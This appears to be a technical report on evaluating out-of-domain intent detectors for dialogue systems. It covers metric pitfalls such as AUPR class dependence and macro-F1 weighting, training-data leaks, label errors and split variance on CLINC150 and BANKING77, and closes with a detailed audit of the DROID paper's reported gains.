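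The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) also depends on which class is treated as positive, and comparing values that use different positive classes can produce large differences. On CLINC150, Marek and colleagues list an AUPR of 98.0 for their classifier without artificial examples and 58.2 for their reproduction of an older method, although the AUROCs are only two points apart (90.9 and 88.8). They state that OOD is the positive class. But at 90% recall the classifier wrongly rejects 21% of in-domain queries, or about 944 of 4,500, so its precision is below 50%. Even if precision were perfect at every lower recall, the AUPR could not exceed about 95. The 98.0 was presumably calculated with in-domain queries as the positive class, and the 40-point gap mostly reflects this change of definition.

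### Precision-recall area and the OOD share

AUPR is sensitive to class imbalance, and AUROC is not. Gangal and colleagues also write the reverse, that AUPR, unlike AUROC, is "insensitive to class imbalance", and cite Davis and Goadrich. But Davis and Goadrich recommend precision-recall curves for skewed data because precision is affected by a large number of negatives. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* (2012) states that, for a given ROC curve, the precision-recall curve varies with the class skew.

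McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a formula that shows the dependence. In this report's notation,

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) × average of F(t)/Q(t)

The average runs over the scores t of the OOD requests. F(t) is the false rejection rate with the threshold at t, and Q(t) is the share of all requests rejected at that threshold. If the scores are random, F(t) equals Q(t) and the area equals π, the share of requests that are OOD. Chance level is therefore 0.18 on CLINC150's test set and 0.72 on Powerplay11, so an AUPR of 0.70 is good on CLINC150 but below chance on Powerplay11.

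AUPR is still useful when false alarms are especially harmful and only the highest-scoring items matter. McDermott and colleagues show that correcting a wrongly ordered pair of neighbouring scores improves AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair falls, but improves AUPR more when the scores are high. They recommend AUROC when the use is unknown or when misses do more harm than false alarms. They also found 424 papers claiming that AUPR is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 144 cited Davis and Goadrich, who do not make that claim about the area under the curve.

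The areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves can rank detectors in opposite orders. Davis and Goadrich construct an example with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives in which one curve has a ROC area of 0.813 and a precision-recall area of 0.514, while the other has 0.875 and 0.038. They also prove that a detector that is better everywhere on one kind of curve is better everywhere on the other, so the choice of area can affect the ranking only when the curves cross.

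A prompted language model that returns only labels gives a single precision-recall point, which makes its AUPR especially unreliable. Joining precision-recall points with straight lines is wrong. In one of Davis and Goadrich's examples, with a single point at 2% recall and perfect precision, the straight line gives an area of 0.50, while the correct curve gives 0.031.

### Macro-F1 and the weight of the OOD class

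Macro-F1 on CLINC150 averages the F1 scores of 151 classes, so the OOD class has a weight of 1/151. If its F1 fell from 0.80 to zero, that drop alone would lower the average by only about half a percentage point.

Missed OOD requests also lower the precision of the intents the system assigns them to, and this indirect effect on macro-F1 depends on how the requests are distributed. A system that misses every OOD request can still have a high macro-F1. Suppose a system classifies all supported requests perfectly but rejects nothing, and each of the 150 intents has 30 test requests. If the 1,000 OOD requests spread evenly over the intents, each intent's F1 falls to 0.90 and macro-F1 is 0.894. If they all go to ten intents, those ten fall to 0.375, the others stay at 1 and macro-F1 is 0.952.

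With two supported intents, by contrast, the OOD class has a weight of one third, so the meaning of macro-F1 changes with the share of intents that are known. Researchers should report F1 separately for known intents and for the OOD class, as both *DROID* and Qian and colleagues do. The multi-cluster method described earlier shows the need for both scores, since it had the best OOD F1 in its comparison but by far the worst in-domain F1.

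OOD F1 depends on the share of test requests that are OOD. If a detector catches 90% of OOD requests and wrongly rejects 5% of in-domain ones, its F1 falls from 93.9 to 87.8 when the OOD share falls from 75% to 25%. In *DROID*'s tests on BANKING77 with all the labels, OOD F1 fell from 95.6 to 90.5 as the share of known intents rose from 25% to 75%, but this drop doesn't necessarily mean that detection gets harder with more known intents.

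### Comparing systems at the same false rejection rate

Higher recall may only mean that a system rejects more requests. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tests models that choose from a short list of intents retrieved for each request. When the list grew from two intents to ten, one model, Laya, raised its recall on 100 of CLINC150's OOD queries from 83% to 99%. Its false rejection rate, among requests whose correct intent was on the list, also rose, from 15.2% to 48.8%. Recall fell from 84% to 75% for Jev and from 85% to 63% for Qwen, but both kept lower false rejection rates than Laya. Recall alone would rank Laya with ten intents first, although it rejects nearly half of the supported requests it could have handled.

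A test set with only OOD items can show how readily a model rejects inputs, but not how well it tells OOD items from in-domain ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* makes this point about its own test, which gave four language models documents that belonged to none of the 16 listed categories. The share they rejected ranged from 3.1% to 64.2%, depending on the model and the prompt.

The remedy is to compare recall at the same false rejection rate. If one system returns only labels, the other system's threshold can be set to match its false rejection rate. Rodrigues and Vas, for example, could have set RoBERTa's threshold to match Claude Haiku 4.5's false rejection rate of 3.5%. If both systems return scores, a curve of recall against in-domain accuracy, like the one Arora and colleagues plotted for HINT3, shows the results at every threshold.

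### A minimum report

A report on an OOD detector should contain at least the following:

- **In-domain accuracy after rejection,** because accuracy measured before the threshold applies hides the false rejections.
- **OOD recall at fixed false rejection rates,** such as 1%, 5% and 10%, with the number of OOD requests in the test.
- **AUROC,** as a summary of the ranking that does not depend on the OOD share.
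- **Separate results for near and far OOD requests,** at the same threshold.
- **The threshold rule,** including the data that the developers used to set it.

Results for near and far OOD requests should be reported separately because a pooled figure can hide a weakness. Qian and colleagues trained an extra OOD class mostly on held-out intents. It caught 92.8% of near OOD requests but only 32.7% of far ones, although far requests are usually easier to catch. Their own method, which lowers confidence on requests far from the training examples, caught 80.8% and 71.4%. The pooled recalls, 64.8% for the extra class and 79.3% for their method, show that their method is better overall on those tests, but not that the extra class fails on topics missing from its training data.

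It also helps to report the false rejection rate for supported requests with unfamiliar wording. *SCOPE*, for example, tests changes in what users want separately from changes in how they word it. Several training runs are also needed, because random variation alone can change which detector ranks first. *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier, 2022) reports this result for images.

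An evaluation can leave out precision, F1 and expected cost, because readers can calculate them for their own traffic from recall and the false-rejection rate. For example, a bank that expects 5% of its requests to be OOD can work out from "80% recall at 5% false rejections" that about 46% of its fallback replies will go to OOD requests.

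## Checking a reported result for leaks and unfair comparisons

A correctly computed score can still mislead if OOD data got into training or if the systems in a table were evaluated on different test sets. Readers can often detect these faults from a paper's counts and tables, without running code. The training data are worth checking first because a fault there affects every later number.

### OOD queries in the training file

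The main CLINC150 file from Larson and colleagues has 15,000 in-domain training queries and 100 out-of-domain ones, and the "plus" version has 250 out-of-domain ones. A team that loads either file unfiltered trains on real out-of-domain requests, even if it reports using none. The copy that comes with TensorFlow keeps the 100 queries in a separate split, so its main training split has none.

Counting the queries and labels usually shows whether the CLINC150 training data include OOD queries. A training set of 15,100 or 15,250 queries includes them, and so does one with 151 labels. The standard test set has 5,500 queries. A test set of 5,700 means that the researchers moved all 1,200 OOD queries into it, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did, which leaves none for training.

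This leak can raise or lower the score. An ordinary classifier learns the extra class and can reject requests without a threshold. A distance detector may get worse if the code treats the OOD label as one more intent, because test queries that resemble the 100 OOD training queries then look supported. A script that draws the known intents at random from all 151 labels can also pick the OOD label as a supported intent. The remedy is to delete that label first and to publish the number of requests per label in each split.

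Some papers openly compare systems trained with and without these queries. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, RoBERTa was trained on the plus version and Claude was not, so RoBERTa's OOD recall of 58.1% is a supervised result and should not appear in a table beside detectors trained on supported queries alone. The paper's confidence intervals and significance tests show how much the results could vary with a different sample of test queries, but they can't correct for a difference in training data.

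### A supported class counted as OOD

The reverse mistake is to leave a class in the training data and then call it OOD in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a case found while checking a detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off parts of a trained model, records how the model's output changes, and measures how far those changes are from the changes for in-domain documents. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, well below chance. The "OOD" documents were memos, a class the model had been trained on.

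The same thing would happen at the bank if a detector were trained on transfer, balance and lost-card requests, and the lost-card requests in the test were relabelled as OOD. New lost-card requests lie close to the old ones, so a distance detector accepts them, and every acceptance counts as an error. On average, such a class should have an AUROC of about 0.5, because it is another supported class, or lower if its requests are more typical than most.

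Balachandran removed the memos, retrained the models and tested again. The table shows average AUROC over five training runs. The last row is for a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups, so it shows whether the information needed to separate them is present.

| Method | Memos in training | Memos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Audited detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.555 | 0.937 |
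| Nearest neighbours | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Classifier with OOD labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The first column suggests a test for this kind of leak. A model that has trained on a class can separate it from the others almost perfectly, so a supervised classifier does very well while detectors without OOD labels do badly. Balachandran's rule flags a leak if the supervised AUROC is at least 0.95 and the AUROCs for Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours are both below 0.65.

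On image datasets with known leaks, the rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and correctly passed 31 of 32 clean cases. Both misses involved photographs of cats, which the detectors treated as unusual even though the training data included cats. The false alarm came from a model trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, whose broad categories overlap with CIFAR-100's narrow ones. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are wide (70% to 97% for leaks caught and 84% to 99% for clean cases passed). The 52 cases also come from only four trained models.

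The rule also did poorly on the leak that inspired it. It flagged the memos in only two of five runs when applied to the model's ordinary output vectors, which is how Balachandran recommends using it.

The evidence from text is weaker than the paper implies. Balachandran trained 15 RoBERTa models on newsgroup posts, each with one class properly removed, and says that this confirms both the leak and its correction outside documents. But the memos are the only leaked class in the document and text experiments. The newsgroup results therefore show that the rule avoids false alarms on text, including on one hard class where the best detector reached only 0.57, but not that it catches leaks. The rule could also raise more false alarms on intents than on newsgroups, because a supervised classifier may easily separate a held-out banking intent that is hard to detect without labels.

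A simpler check for a dialogue dataset is to search the training file for the names and texts of the held-out intents. Balachandran's rule is useful when the labels are missing or have been renamed. An AUROC below 0.5 may also occur because the code reversed the sign of the score, or because the score follows something irrelevant, as plain likelihood followed text length in an earlier example.

### Borrowed sentences and adapted encoders

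Training on borrowed sentences is legitimate, but they may resemble the test requests. SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia articles are a common source, and Larson and colleagues took some of the topics for CLINC150's OOD queries from Wikipedia. Zawbaa and colleagues argue that overlap is unlikely because SQuAD covers all topics while their test datasets are "specific closed-domain datasets". They did not measure the overlap, and they overlook that all their tests include the 1,200 CLINC150 OOD queries, which are not confined to any domain.

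A team can check for overlap between the borrowed sentences and the OOD test requests by encoding both with a sentence encoder, finding the closest borrowed sentence for each request, and reading the closest pairs. Removing near-duplicates can still leave sentences that share topics with the test requests, so the team can also retrain with negatives from another source and see whether the gain remains. When Zhan and colleagues retrained this way on CLINC150, overall accuracy fell by less than a point, so topic overlap probably explains little of their result.

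An adapted encoder is harder to check. Many methods first train the encoder on unlabelled text from the target dataset. If that text includes requests from the held-out intents, the encoder has already learned to represent them, even though nobody told it that they were OOD. A team with a log of real traffic has such text and may use it. A team launching a new assistant does not, so its results may be worse than the published ones. (A language model may have seen the same public requests in pretraining, which raises a similar doubt.)

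A large gain from adapting an encoder to the dataset that supplied the test requests can be a sign of a leak. *DROID* reports such a gain on BANKING77. With a quarter of intents known and all labels used, in-domain F1 was 65.6 with a general version of one of its two encoders, 90.8 after that encoder was adapted to CLINC150 text, and 62.4 after it was adapted to questions from a technical forum. CLINC150 contains banking requests, which may have helped, but it also supplied a third of the OOD requests in that test. To rule out this kind of leak, researchers should adapt the encoder only to training requests from the known intents and also report the result without adaptation.

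### Wrong labels

*Label Errors in BANKING77* (Ying and Thomas, 2022) used two automatic methods to look for mislabeled utterances among the dataset's 10,003 training examples. The first flagged 965 utterances whose label disagreed with the predictions of a classifier trained on the rest of the data. The second flagged 590 that were very similar to an utterance with a different label. Together they flagged 1,428, or 14%.

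That is an estimate of possible errors, and nobody checked the whole list by hand. Only 127 utterances appear on both lists, and the methods gave different labels for 47 of those. Removing all flagged utterances, including those in the test data, raised a classifier's F1 from 0.878 to 0.920. Removing test utterances that are hard to classify would raise the score even if every label were correct.

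Many of the flagged labels probably reflect overlapping intents, which matters a lot when researchers hold intents out. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labeled "card_arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labeled "card_delivery_estimate". If the second intent is held out and the first is supported, a detector must accept one question and reject the other. The OOD requests in BANKING77-OOS include questions about delivery times, so some of the errors measured on it may be correct decisions.

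Nobody seems to have published a full audit of CLINC150's OOD queries. The known mistakes, such as the weather request that Podolskiy and colleagues noticed, come from reading a detector's errors. The effect of such mistakes is easy to calculate. If a share e of the OOD test queries actually match a supported intent, and the detector treats these like other supported requests, then

measured recall = (1 − e) × true recall + e × false rejection rate

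If 5% of the 1,000 OOD test queries are mislabelled in-domain queries, a perfect detector accepts those 50 and has a measured recall of 95%. A detector with a true recall of 90% and a false rejection rate of 5% has a measured recall of 85.75%.

FPR@95 is even more sensitive to mislabelling. If 5% of the 1,000 OOD queries are mislabelled, the perfect detector can reach 95% recall without rejecting any supported requests. At 6%, it catches all 940 true OOD queries but must also reject 10 of the 60 mislabelled ones. Since those look like supported requests, the threshold also rejects about one in six supported requests, and FPR@95 jumps from zero to about 17%.

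Published results limit how many labelling errors CLINC150 can contain. If supported queries mislabelled as out-of-domain are worded like other supported queries, a detector will rank them above a random supported query only half of the time. AUROC then cannot exceed 1 − e/2, where e is the fraction of queries labelled out-of-domain that are actually supported. Podolskiy and colleagues reached 98.4%, which implies that e is at most about 3%.

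Two people who don't see the detector's output should relabel the OOD requests. If there are too many, they should relabel a random sample plus the requests that several different detectors accept. Relabelling only one detector's errors would favour that detector.

### The luck of the split

When researchers hold out intents, the score depends on which ones they draw. Gangal and colleagues averaged five draws on SNIPS with 75% of the data known. Softmax confidence had the best average FPR@95 in the table, 16.68 ± 18.06, compared with 18.48 ± 11.26 for their best generative classifier, which led on AUROC. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error for softmax confidence is 18.06/√5, or 8.1 points, and a 95% interval runs from zero to about 39%. A standard deviation larger than the average suggests that a few draws had very high false positive rates while the others were close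 to zero.

Comparing methods on the same draws removes much of this noise. Suppose two detectors get these false rejection rates on five shared splits:

| Split | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 46 | 39 | 7 |

The averages are 16.6 and 13.0, with standard deviations of 18 and 15, so an unpaired comparison finds no significant difference. But B is better on every split. The differences average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 2.4, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.03.

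For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, an unpaired comparison needs about 15.7 × s²/d² splits per method, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. With s = 18 and d = 5 points, that is about 200 splits. A paired comparison needs about 7.8 × s²/d², where s is the standard deviation of the differences. With s = 6 and the same d, that is about 12 splits, and about two more are needed because the standard deviation is itself an estimate.

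Kirchheim and colleagues found that comparisons based on five splits can be unreliable for image data. They ran each of five methods on 1,000 random splits per dataset, then repeatedly drew five results per method to see which method came first. Three of the methods each had a substantial chance of doing so. With an unpaired test, five splits were enough to detect a significant difference for only six pairings of method and dataset, and for some pairings even 1,000 were not enough.

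SNIPS has only seven intents, so instead of sampling splits, researchers can run a small classifier on all 7 that hold out one intent and all 21 that hold out two. For larger datasets, ten shared splits are a reasonable start. Researchers can then compute the standard deviation of the differences and add splits if the formula gives a number above ten. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used ten, but with 75% of intents known on BANKING77, their refined boundary method's improvement in OOD F1 over the original was significant only at the 10% level.

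McNemar's test compares two systems by counting the requests that only one of them gets right. It suits CLINC150's OOD queries because they are varied. When the OOD requests come from just two held-out intents, the test would treat hundreds of similar requests as independent evidence, so the unit of comparison has to be the split.

Results can also vary between runs of the same test. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes a system of language models that creates its own categories and sorts texts into them. One run put 109 of CLINC150's 1,000 OOD test queries into categories for supported requests. Another run created categories for trivia and household advice and put 711 of the queries in them. A team that tests such a system should run it several times and report every result.

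### Different tests under the same name

"BANKING77 with 75% of intents known" can refer to at least two different test sets. Zhang, Xu and colleagues use the dataset's 3,080 test requests, 40 per intent. With 58 intents known, 2,320 requests are in-domain and 760 are OOD. *DROID* adds CLINC150's 1,200 OOD queries, so 1,960 of its 4,280 requests are OOD, and most of those have nothing to do with banking. This raises the OOD share from 25% to 46% and makes the average OOD request much easier to detect. Both changes raise OOD F1 even if the detector is no better.

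Identical figures in two papers suggest that the later paper reused results from an earlier test. All eleven older methods that *DROID* shares with the earlier paper have exactly the same BANKING77 scores in both, to two decimals. That would be practically impossible if *DROID* had rerun them with 1,200 extra requests. Zawbaa and colleagues also say they followed results already published by the benchmark platform. *DROID* also seems to contain a copying error, because its softmax row for StackOverflow repeats its CLINC150 row. The earlier paper gives OOD F1 scores between 12 and 38 for that method on StackOverflow, whereas *DROID* gives 59 to 64.

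### An audit of DROID on BANKING77

*DROID* reports its largest gain on BANKING77 with 75% of intents known, where its OOD F1 is 91.2, compared with 69.4 for the refined boundary method of Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

The system in *DROID* probably did not train on the intents used to test it, though two details suggest it might have. With a quarter of intents known, the data summary lists 6,884 requests from held-out intents under training, and Zawbaa and colleagues write of the earlier version that "unselected intents and synthetic outliers were utilized as OOS examples". But *DROID* also says that OOD examples make up 20% to 40% of each training batch. The 2,119 supported requests and 1,000 artificial examples give an OOD share of 32%, while adding the 6,884 would raise it to 79%. The summary therefore probably lists requests that the researchers removed. The code for the earlier version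 is public, and counting its training examples would show whether that version trained on held-out intents.

The next problem is the test. The older method's published accuracy and OOD F1 fit a detector that catches 570 of the 760 held-out requests and wrongly rejects 313 of the 2,320 supported ones. Suppose it also caught 95% of the 1,200 added queries, or 1,140. It would then catch 1,710 of 1,960 OOD requests and reject 2,023 requests in all, so its OOD F1 would be

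2 × 1,710 / (1,960 + 2,023) = 85.9%

Adding the queries would remove about three quarters of *DROID*'s 22-point lead. If the older method detected only 80% of them, its F1 would be 80.5, and the lead would still shrink by half.

The encoder may account for the rest. The table compares OOD F1 on BANKING77, and its estimates use the same 95% assumption. The *DROID* figures come from its encoder experiment with all labels, so they differ slightly from its main results.

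| Intents known | Older method, original test | Older method, estimate for larger test | *DROID*, general encoders | *DROID*, one encoder adapted to CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 86.6 | 90.4 | 89.8 | 95.6 |
| 75% | 69.4 | 85.9 | 83.8 | 90.5 |

Without the adapted encoder, *DROID* does no better than the estimate for the older method. Its in-domain F1 is also lower, at 65.6 against 73.1 with a quarter of intents known and 84.5 against 85.9 with three quarters. The added requests put *DROID* at a slight disadvantage on that measure, since wrongly accepted requests lower the precision of the supported intents. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on adapting an encoder to CLINC150, the dataset that supplied 1,200 of its OOD test requests. *DROID* calls the adaptation text "in-domain", which doesn't make clear whether it included those 1,200 requests. Even if it didn't, the encoder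 could have learned to recognise the style of CLINC150 requests and so distinguish them from BANKING77's.

A smaller fault is the use of Wikipedia questions to tune the threshold, described earlier. Another is that *DROID* covers ten splits but gives no standard deviations or paired tests for its main results. Their absence matters little for a 22-point lead, but they would be needed to support a lead of a few points on equal tests.

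Both papers put the same 1,200 OOD queries in the CLINC150 test, so test composition is not a problem for that comparison. *DROID* leads by 6.5 points of OOD F1 when 75% of intents are known. But the encoder question is more serious on CLINC150, because the text used to adapt the encoder comes from the same dataset as the held-out intents.

The published figures therefore do not show that *DROID* detects unsupported banking requests better than the older method. A fair rerun would test both methods on the original 3,080 requests with the same ten splits. Both would use the same encoder, adapted only to training requests from the known intents, with thresholds chosen to give the same false rejection rate on in-domain validation requests.
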